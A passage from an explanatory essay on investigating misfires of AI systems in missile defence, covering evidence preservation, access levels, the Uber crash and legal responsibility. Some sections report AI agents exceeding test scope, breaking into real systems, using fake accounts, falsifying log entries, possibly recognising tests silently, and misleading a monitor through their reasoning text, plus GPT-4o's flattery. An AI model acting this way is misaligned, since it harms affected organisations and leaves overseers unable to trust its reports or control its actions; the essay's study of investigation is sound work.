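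Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may be better trained, or they may recognise tests. Reading the models' text cannot settle this, because a model may recognise that it is being tested without writing it down.

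### Compared with a silent classifier

Investigators still learned much more about these models than they could have from a classifier that writes nothing. The reasoning text gave them a timeline and showed when Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, so they knew where to start resampling. They could add evidence by typing a line, whereas removing jamming from a radar recording takes a simulator. Opus 4.7's own statements pointed to authorisation as the factor to test, and the test confirmed it.

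But reasoning text can also mislead. The text in the Mythos 5 transcript misled the company in its July report, and it also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic later tried on the transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the reasoning text was included and about 50% when it was removed. In the research model's case, however, the monitor detected the harm only when the model's text mentioned it. Removing the reasoning text therefore doesn't always help, and investigators are better off examining a transcript both with and without it.

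A classifier is also easier to study than Mythos 5 in some respects. Its misfire may involve only one input and one output, so investigators can rerun it thousands of times. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, and its earlier actions affected the later ones.

A good explanation gives the criterion the system used, the fault, and a change that would have prevented the misfire. Anthropic's assessment is strongest on the preventive change. Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, and clear limits on the task or a working way to give up would have made some of them less likely. The assessment also gives good evidence of a fault in how the models handled evidence. But Anthropic can't state the criterion Mythos 5 used to decide to continue, despite having thousands of words of reasoning and full access to the model.

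A language model in a missile defence system might not leave even that much text. In their prompt, Autenrieb and Ostermann ask for only a list of target numbers, and longer reasoning would take time that a crew may not have. Investigators could question the model after a misfire, but in Anthropic's tests, such follow-up answers changed with the timing and wording of the question.

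## Records, access and independence in an investigation

Replays, influence estimates and readings of activations all depend on saved material. Investigators also need permission to see it and to publish what they find.

### What has to survive

After a misfire by a system with a learned component, investigators need:

- the raw sensor data that the component received
- the history of each track, including any merging or relabelling
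- every component's output and confidence, with the time
- the exact weights, the software version, and settings such as the firing threshold and the loaded IFF codes
- what the operators' displays showed and what the operators did.

Investigators can use the raw data and the weights to run a replay, and the outputs to find which component went wrong first. They need the record of the displays to judge whether a crew that trusted a wrong label was careless or had no way of knowing better.

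### Which records vanish first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence from AI systems by how quickly it disappears. They advise investigators to start with the shortest-lived evidence they can reach, just as computer forensics experts copy a machine's memory before its disks. Their list covers AI systems in general, so the right-hand column below adds rough equivalents in a missile defence.

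| Order | Evidence | Equivalent in a missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chips | Activations during one classification |
| 2 | The full input given to the model | The radar image and track data that the classifier received |
| 3 | Data in transit | Messages between radar, classifier, launcher and other ships |
| 4 | Working memory of the host computer | Clock count, current tracks, temporary settings |
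| 5 | Logs of requests and outputs | Labels, scores and times |
| 6 | Documents the model can search | Threat libraries and other reference tables |
| 7 | Records of an agent's actions and memory | Weapon assignments and launch commands |
| 8 | Weights | Weights |
| 9 | Training data and its history | Radar recordings and their labels |

Investigators will have the short-lived records, such as the input and activations, only if engineers arranged to save them before the misfire. Losing the activations matters least, because engineers can usually recompute them from the saved input and weights. The input is the most important of these records because nobody can recompute it.

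Restarting a faulty system can restore the defence but erase evidence that investigators need. At Dhahran, restarting the Patriot's computer would have cleared its timing error and erased the clock count that revealed it. A crew under attack is right to restart a faulty system, so the system has to copy its internal state to permanent storage while it runs.

Raw radar data take up a lot of space. A radar that produced a hypothetical one gigabyte per second would fill about 86 terabytes a day. Engineers might therefore keep only the last few minutes and save them permanently when the system fires. This recorder would save nothing if the system failed to fire at a threat. The crew would need a way to save the data by hand, and the recorder would have to hold enough that they could notice the failure before the data were overwritten.

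### Archiving and signing the weights

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank weights among the most stable evidence. That is reasonable for a copy in a company's archive, but the copy on a warship may be much less stable. If Lockheed Martin can prepare new "weights" files for Aegis in hours, as it says, a ship might install new ones before an investigator arrives.

Storing every version of the model would take little space. ResNet-50, an image network with 25.5 million parameters, takes up about 102 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Even if engineers replaced it every hour, a year's 8,760 versions would take up about 0.9 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

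Engineers also have to be able to show that nobody has altered the files in an archive. They can run each file through a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight from 0.731 to 0.732 would produce a completely different fingerprint. They can then sign the fingerprint with a secret cryptographic key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it.

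A valid signature on a model file doesn't prove that the system was using that file when it fired. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term "model version attestation" for a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a particular behaviour to the model version and settings that produced it. A defensive system could provide this by including a fingerprint of its loaded weights in the record of every engagement.

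A navy could also give an ally the network's fingerprint on the day of a misfire without revealing anything useful about the weights. If the ally's experts later got permission to examine the network, they could confirm that it was the same one.

### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access to an AI system:

- White-box: the investigator has the weights, the training data and the records of how developers produced the model.
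- Grey-box: the investigator has the records of the system in use, such as logs, inputs and settings, but not the weights or training data.
- Black-box: the investigator sees only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour.

In an invented case, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and three parties differ in what they can establish about the cause. The company that supplied the model traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples, with high confidence. The firm can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the assistant misbehaves systematically, but not whether the model or its inputs are to blame. The supplier has already updated the model by the time the regulator investigates.

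The same analysis applies to a misfire. Suppose a warship equipped with network B, which misclassifies aircraft over the sea as missiles, shoots down an ally's jet.

| Investigator | Evidence | Firm conclusions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (white-box) | Weights, training data, design documents | The sea caused the label; the training data had no aircraft over the sea | What the crew saw and why they did not intervene |
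| Operating navy (grey-box) | Recorded input, logs, displays, a working copy of the system | What each component reported; whether the crew followed procedure | Why the network came to rely on the sea |
| Ally (black-box) | Wreckage, flight recorder, its own radar and radio records | How the jet flew and perhaps whether its transponder worked | Whether the classifier, the firing threshold or the crew was at fault |

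The manufacturer's conclusion depends on the navy handing over the recorded radar data, which may be secret. The navy might be able to investigate part of the cause itself, even if the manufacturer has sealed the weights inside the system. To replay the event with land in place of the sea, it needs only a copy of the system that it can run on altered inputs. It could then establish that the background mattered, but not where the network learned to rely on it. The navy's right to run such tests could depend on the purchase contract.

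The ally is in the weakest position. It could build a substitute model that imitates the system's known behaviour, but a finding about the substitute may not hold for the original. The ally's conclusions about its own aircraft could still be the firmest in the investigation. Confidence should therefore be graded separately for each claim, as it is in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example.

Investigators often have direct access to only part of the evidence. After the Tornado shootdown, Britain had the evidence about the aircraft's transponder, but the Patriot battery and its crew were American. The RAF board could still describe the Patriot's classification criteria, presumably because the Americans had shared them.

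Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the people harmed in an incident often cannot get the evidence that would best explain it. Their ranking by access leaves out motive. The manufacturer can reach the firmest conclusions about the network, but it has the strongest reason to blame the crew. They caution that even with full access, methods such as training-data attribution give indications rather than automatic proof. They present their scheme as a first framework, and nobody has yet tested it across a range of real investigations.

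### The Uber crash, second by second

A car crash is the best public example of what good records can explain. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software logged as the car approached her at about 44 miles per hour.

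| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
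| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected her in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. By 2018, developers commonly used trained networks to classify objects from lidar and camera data. The NTSB's explanation concerns what the rest of the software did with the classifier's labels, so it doesn't depend on how the classifier worked internally.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along it. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects that were either standing still or moving along the next lane.

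Correctly labelling the person as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the designers had not set up the software to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but another design choice delayed its response. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It did not warn her during that second. When the second was up, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. It could not, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02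 seconds before impact.

The logged speeds show how much those limits mattered. At 1.2 seconds the car was moving at about 19.3 metres per second and had roughly 22 metres to go. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. In that time the car would have covered about 25 metres. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate, it would have stopped in

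19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres,

plus the distance it covered while the brakes took hold. It might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

### Testing the explanation

The NTSB's account has the three parts of a good explanation. The criteria for predicting paths and braking were written down. The system discarded past positions, a fault that would produce the failure recorded in the log. Two companies then tested changes that might have prevented the crash.

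Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which kept an object's past positions and allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In the simulation, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The old software never classified her correctly, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping past positions.

Judging by the log, the car could have stopped in time even with the wrong label, if the software had predicted her path correctly and braked without the one-second delay. At 2.6 seconds, when the software classified her as a bicycle, the car had about 50 metres left, and by the same arithmetic it could have stopped in about 42 within its normal limits.

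Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking system. That system was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been somewhat worse.

The NTSB nevertheless gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. As with the Tornado, any one of several changes could have prevented the death.

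### Records at the boundaries

The investigators could explain the crash because Uber had recorded the detections, labels, predicted paths and planned actions that passed between components. Designers of a defensive system could record the data passed at every step from radar echo to launch. Investigators would then be able to tell whether the classifier gave a wrong label, the tracker merged two aircraft, or a later rule mishandled a correct output. They would also have the inputs they need to replay the event.

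Even the Uber records left it unclear whether the planned slowdown began before the operator took the wheel, because of a slight communication delay. In a missile engagement that lasts seconds, a similar delay could leave investigators unable to tell whether a crew's veto came before or after the launch command, so the components need synchronised clocks.

A recording can also misrepresent what a person could see. The woman appears in the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the video. Investigators would similarly need to check a replay of a radar display against the equipment the crew used.

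A fault in data recording could make Uber's software hand control back to the operator, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation. A missile defence system must keep working in combat even if its recorder fails, but it could warn the crew of the failure, and commanders could require a working recorder for exercises and routine patrols. In 1991, by contrast, US commanders refused portable recorders for their Patriots.

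Records of what passes between components explain much less when the error lies entirely within one component. In the Uber crash, the labels kept changing, and written rules made the consequences worse. If network B had labelled a jet "missile" with a steady score of 0.91, and every later component had worked as designed, the log would show that the classifier was wrong but not why. The NTSB's explanation of the Uber crash similarly doesn't establish why the labels alternated.

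Designers can also replace the separate stages with one network that takes in radar data and puts out a weapon assignment. Such a system has no intermediate labels or predicted paths to record.

### Who supplied the evidence

The NTSB is independent, but Uber and Volvo staff took part in its investigation. The vehicle automation group had three members: an NTSB investigator as chairman, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division, and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. The NTSB built its timeline from a data summary and a playback that Uber provided.

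This arrangement gave the investigators access to people who understood the software, but it also gave Uber some influence over what the investigators saw. They could partly check Uber's data against the Volvo's control modules, which had recorded the car's movements for 8 to 15 seconds around the impact, and the two sets of data matched. But the modules didn't record the labels or predicted paths that explained the crash, so the investigators relied on Uber for that evidence.

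A defensive system could have a second recorder that the manufacturer does not control. Other ships, aircraft and allied radars may also hold independent records of the same tracks.

### What an incident report should contain

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a way to decide what information people need after an incident involving an AI agent, a program that acts through tools such as web browsers. They look for causes in the system's design and training, the circumstances of its use, and the errors it made while observing, understanding, deciding or acting. They then ask what evidence would test each possible cause.

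Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators of AI agent incidents need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. For a missile defence, those tools would include the radar, the IFF equipment and the datalink. The crew of the *Gettysburg* did not know the state of that equipment, which turned out to be crucial. Ezell and colleagues also list poor visibility into tools as a possible cause of agent incidents.

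One proposal for investigating incidents involving AI agents separates what an incident report should contain from what developers should keep and give to investigators on request. According to the proposal, existing public databases usually leave out sensitive material, such as the text in which an agent reasons about its task, because contributions are voluntary. A similar division would suit military misfires. A short public report could give the sequence of events and the software versions involved, while cleared investigators examined the radar data and model weights.

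The US Navy redacted the *Gettysburg* report it released to the public, so readers can't tell whether the hidden passages would change their understanding of the cause.

Investigators with complete information may still be uncertain of the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company had all the internal evidence but could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused this.

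### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators had unusual access to an AI company in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had already proposed terms for such investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outsiders to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

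Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms of the investigation.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | One publicly available model, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
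| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The investigators did not have access to the research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers didn't either. The investigators therefore could not restart the model from a chosen point with altered evidence, which was the most informative test in Anthropic's study of its own incidents. They could describe in detail what the agents did and wrote, but they had few ways to test why.

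The investigators originally planned a two-day visit. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, which could have over-represented the agents most involved in the attack. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first. Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report.

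They checked whether the records were complete by picking 100 random messages from a message board the agents had used and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. Investigators of a misfire could similarly check whether every launch in the weapon's log matches a track in the radar's log. Some of the agents' transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, so even a complete set of logs could be inaccurate.

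There was too much material for three people to read, so they used AI agents to analyse it, with about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues report that the model made errors they did not notice for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

The investigators took no payment, but they depended on OpenAI's consent. The company set the dates, agreed the seven questions and could redact any non-public information. The investigators had the right to describe the general scope and terms, and they said where a redaction mattered. For example, OpenAI removed some context about how the research model was trained. By contrast, Congress requires the NTSB to investigate transport accidents and determine their probable causes.

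### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic has promised METR broader access to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. According to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with its researchers. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

Those eight weeks ended in November, unless the work started late. METR had not published a report on the incidents by early December 2026, so Anthropic's assessment remains the main account of all four.

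In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. The scan was possible only because Anthropic had kept the records for months before anyone knew they mattered.

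METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic's work, which are easy to confuse with this inquiry. Both concern a company report on the risks of its models, and they show how quickly the terms of access can change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

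*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact such information, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

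The Navy could let an outside reviewer with a security clearance read the full *Gettysburg* report and state publicly whether the redacted passages change its conclusions. The reviewer could do this without releasing any secrets.

Outside investigators are in a stronger position when they hold their own records. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos 5 and reported the model's unsanctioned actions on 4 August. Anthropic published its assessment in October alongside an independent report from the institute. XenoSpectrum reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. Similarly, an ally with its own radar recording of a misfire could check the operating navy's account of where the aircraft flew, even without seeing the network's weights.

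## Responsibility when the cause cannot be stated

Three separate processes dealt with the death in the Uber crash. Uber settled with the victim's husband and daughter within two weeks, long before there was a technical explanation. The NTSB took 20 months to explain the crash and recommend changes. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The court could sentence the operator without knowing why the software's labels kept changing.

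### Three purposes of an inquiry

An inquiry into a misfire may aim to prevent a repeat, to judge a person's conduct, or to give the victims or another state an explanation. Suppose a warship's neural network mistakes an ally's jet over the sea for a missile, and the ship shoots the jet down.

To prevent a repeat, the navy needs a change that would have stopped the misfire and that it can make on every ship whose network has the same weights. It can do this without a full explanation, but the less it knows, the more it may have to restrict the system. If it knows only that the network mislabelled a jet, it may have to turn off automatic engagement everywhere. If a replay shows that the network mislabelled the jet because it was over the sea, the navy can turn off automatic engagement only where friendly aircraft fly over water, and record such flights for retraining.

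To judge the captain, investigators need to establish what he knew, what he should have known and what he could have done in the time available. Trusting the network's label might have been careless if the manufacturer had warned him that the training data contained no aircraft over the sea, but it might have been reasonable without that warning, even though the network made the same error in both cases. The Navy judged the captain of the *Gettysburg* in much the same way, by what his crew could have known.

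The ally and the pilot's family want to know whose weapon fired, whether the shot was lawful and what the navy will do about it, and they need enough evidence to check the answers. Compensation does not require agreement about fault. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

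These purposes can conflict, because witnesses have less reason to be frank if their words may be used in a prosecution. International rules for civil aviation therefore make prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation, and US law keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages. A military that uses one inquiry for all three purposes may learn less about the cause.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

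In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In simplified form, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they could have foreseen or controlled it.
2. When a learned component causes a misfire, nobody could have foreseen or controlled its output.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for the misfire.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. He considered blaming the programmers, who may have warned that the weapon could choose wrong targets; the commander, who did not choose the target; and the machine, which nobody can meaningfully punish. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths, so he concluded that using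 such weapons would be unethical.

Both philosophers were thinking of machines more independent than a radar classifier. Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep changing their own rules during use. A classifier with fixed weights does not change during use, so engineers can test the same function that the ship will use. Testing may still miss the situation in which the classifier fails.

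### Commanders and the decision to deploy

A common reply to the second premise is that somebody decided to use the system, even if nobody chose its output. The Pentagon's law of war manual reflects this view by placing legal duties on persons, not weapons. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggested that explainable AI would strengthen the reply. If officers could study a system's explanations in simulations before deciding which tasks to give it, investigators could trace later failures to those who assigned the tasks.

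Commanders can often foresee that a misfire is likely without being able to foresee which one will happen. Suppose tests show that a system wrongly engages one friendly track in 1,000, and a commander expects it to process 500 such tracks during a deployment. The chance of at least one misfire is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

A commander who knows this figure can't call a misfire unforeseeable, and legal responsibility does not require predicting the exact mechanism. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal study of opaque AI in weapons, gives the example of a gust of wind that blows a missile into an apartment block. The wind is the direct cause, but under most legal systems the person who launched the missile still counts as having caused the harm if a reasonable person could have foreseen it.

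Taking a risk is different from intending a death. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires a defendant to have known that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A small risk on each track would hardly meet that requirement. Some courts have used a lower standard, under which being aware of a risk and accepting it is enough, but even that standard is not met if the commander knew nothing of the risk. The law of armed conflict also tolerates reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

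Much of this would apply equally to written rules. When nobody is guilty of a crime, it may be because nobody committed one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 did not intend to kill allies, and being able to read the classification criteria did not change that.

Opacity matters more when guilt depends on what a person asked the software to do. *Algorithmic fog of war* discusses Michael Coscia, a trader convicted in the United States of using an algorithm to place deceptive orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program with that function. If he had asked only for maximum profit and the program had learned to place deceptive orders by itself, prosecutors would have found intent much harder to prove. The paper warns that opacity could protect designers and users by keeping them ignorant.

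The remedy is to ask whether the people involved should have known that this kind of failure was possible. Nobody could have predicted which cue network B would learn to favour, but sorting the recordings by object and background would have shown that there were no aircraft over the sea and no missiles over the coast. The kind of failure was therefore foreseeable, and somebody had control over the data. This answers the second premise for network B, but not for every misfire, because some gaps in training data are far less obvious.

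### Many small contributions

Responsibility may also be divided among too many people for any one of them to deserve much blame. Suppose the engineers trained the system on recordings that left out aircraft over the sea, the testers reused those recordings, an admiral lowered the firing threshold because of a missile threat, and the captain had ten seconds to object and did not. Each decision might be defensible, and the misfire might not have happened without all four.

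A Just Security essay on war-crime investigations argues that failures involving AI are likely to have systemic causes more often than to result from one person's misconduct. Programmers and engineers make some of the relevant choices long before an attack, and it may be unclear who was supposed to know what. The essay therefore recommends that investigators look for problems such as poor training or inadequate testing, and consider the state's responsibility as well as individual guilt.

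The blame for an automated system's failure may fall on whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. The operator of Uber's self-driving test car is an imperfect example. She was partly to blame because she was looking towards her phone, but Uber had designed the one-second delay in braking and supervised its operators poorly.

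*Statement on Box V* (2026), from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, says that real accountability is possible only with "meaningful human control" over the weapon. This is persuasive about individual blame. A captain who has ten seconds to use a veto, and must rely on a label he can't check, has little control and should be answerable for little. But the people who decided that ten seconds and an unchecked label would be enough may still be answerable.

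### States and liability without fault

States can be responsible even when no individual is to blame. Under a rule that goes back to the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. If its warship shoots down an airliner, the state can't avoid responsibility by saying that the classifier made the decision.

This settles whose act it was, but not whether the act was unlawful. The duty to take precautions depends on what was feasible and reasonable, so investigators may still have to ask what the navy knew about its classifier. They can ask what it knew as an institution, without finding one person who knew everything.

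Strict liability makes someone pay without proof of fault. *Algorithmic fog of war* notes that it is rare outside civil claims such as those over defective products, and that several scholars oppose it in a military context. Their opposition is most convincing for punishment, since it is unfair to imprison a person who did nothing wrong. It is less convincing for compensation, where the aim is to decide who bears the loss.

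Existing law often blocks such claims in wartime. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that helped build the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system. A US appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because federal law excludes claims arising from combat. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 1988 that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved "reasonably precise specifications", the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. It is unclear how this rule would apply to a neural network, because the government might approve the training data and test scores, but nobody specifies the weights.

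A government could close this gap by promising to compensate the victims of any misfire, whatever the cause. Their families might still want to know why it happened, and payment alone would not prevent another misfire. The responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggested, because a state can nearly always answer for a misfire and investigators can often identify people who took an unreasonable risk. However, there may be no single person who deserves punishment for the death.

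### The case for requiring explicability

Even if someone can always answer for a misfire, it may be wrong to use a weapon whose misfires nobody can explain. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the campaign group Article 36, proposes a legal requirement for explicability, which means that people can understand a technology's inner workings well enough to hold someone accountable for its use. The group argues that this requirement would prohibit some kinds of system, give reviewers of new weapons a basis for examining others, and help courts judge how people used permitted systems.

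*Algorithmic fog of war* similarly concludes from existing duties that using a fully opaque system could itself violate the law. Before a state adopts a weapon, it has to determine whether the weapon can distinguish military from civilian targets, and opacity makes this harder to guarantee outside the test conditions. Before an attack, a commander has to estimate the harm to civilians, which requires knowing how the weapon will respond to its surroundings. After a violation, the state has to prevent another, which is difficult if it can't find the cause.

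*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sets three conditions for lawful use. People must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, limit them as the law requires, and trace them back to the humans responsible.

The effect of the requirement depends on what "fully" means. If an explanation must state the criterion the network used, the requirement would rule out most neural networks in weapons. If it is enough to show by replay which conditions led to the misfire, many networks would pass, provided that the operator kept the weights and the input. *Algorithmic fog of war* is compatible with the second reading, since it accepts that opacity comes in degrees and suggests that commanders would probably need to understand only how inputs affect outputs.

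The duty to prevent repetition also supports a more limited rule than a ban. According to the study, a user who can't correct the cause should withdraw the weapon. A navy could therefore field an opaque classifier and suspend it after a misfire that it can't explain. Suspending a missile defence would leave the ship less protected while the threat remained, so the navy would need a fallback, such as an older classifier with written rules. It would have to compare the risks of using the fallback with those of keeping the opaque classifier in service.

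### The case against relying on explanations

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) warns against expecting too much from explainable AI. He argues that combatants most need to predict when a weapon will work and when it will not. Many autonomous weapons in use contain no AI, and their users do not need to explain each action. For opaque systems, he emphasizes teaming more than explanation, with people training with a particular system until they know how it tends to behave. He compares this with using animals in combat, where a handler can learn what to expect from an animal without fully understanding why it acts as it does.

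Explanations could make a weapon more dangerous. Any explanation short enough to read in combat will omit factors that mattered. An officer might also assume that anyone can operate a system that explains itself, and so cut back on training for it.

Wood mostly criticizes using explanations during an engagement. He accepts that they help engineers find the fault after a system makes a mistake, so his argument gives little reason to drop a requirement aimed at investigations. But it is a reason not to show a ship's crew a heat map and then blame them for misreading it.

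Wood's confidence in prediction and teaming is harder to apply to missile defence. Few crews see enough real attacks to learn a classifier's habits, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had trained without false alarms. Wood also assumes that designers acting in good faith will accept more missed targets in order to reduce wrong engagements. Designers of a missile defence may instead accept more wrong engagements, because a missed missile can sink the ship. Wood considers targeting mistakes much less likely in combat between fighter jets. Reports that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down three American F-15Es give some reason to doubt this, although a human pilot would have been responsible.

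### Testing and limits on use

Instead of asking for explanations, a state could ask for a low misfire rate. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below the *p* that satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials without an error. That is feasible in a simulator, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Another 3,000 recordings of missiles over the sea and aircraft over the coast would not have exposed network B's shortcut.

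States can reduce this problem by limiting where and how they use a weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the governments that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A limit of one engagement before a person has to confirm the next would protect a second friendly jet, but it would be useless against 20 missiles arriving together. The navy could avoid this by applying the limit only when friendly aircraft are nearby, but it would then need to know where they are, which was the problem on the *Gettysburg*.

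Boulanin and colleagues describe a deeper disagreement about whether the law regulates only the effects of an attack or also requires human judgement. Under the first reading, a state may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the results are lawful, so good test results matter a great deal. Under the second, a low error rate is not enough, because a person still has to evaluate the attack. States have not agreed on which reading is right.

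Testing and explanation also depend on each other. Testers need some idea of what might go wrong to choose test conditions, and they can use an explanation of one misfire to decide what to test next. A state that gave up on explanations would find new weaknesses only by chance or in combat.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should stop trying to explain black-box models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand from the start. Her main reason was that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to a model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original.

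Wood retells her example of an image classifier and a picture of a Siberian husky. One heat map shows the evidence for a husky, and another shows the evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps look almost the same, so a person who saw only the first could easily trust the classifier more than they should.

An interpretable model can still learn from data. In a simple case, training picks the conditions and thresholds in a short list such as this invented one:

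- If the track is faster than 640 metres per second, label it a missile.
- Otherwise, if it is lower than 40 metres and gives no IFF reply, label it a missile.
- Otherwise, label it an aircraft.

After a misfire, an investigator could see which line of the model applied. A reviewer might notice beforehand that the second line would classify a low-flying friendly aircraft with a broken transponder as hostile. A readable model can still be wrong, as the Patriot's overly broad criteria showed, but some of its errors are easier to find.

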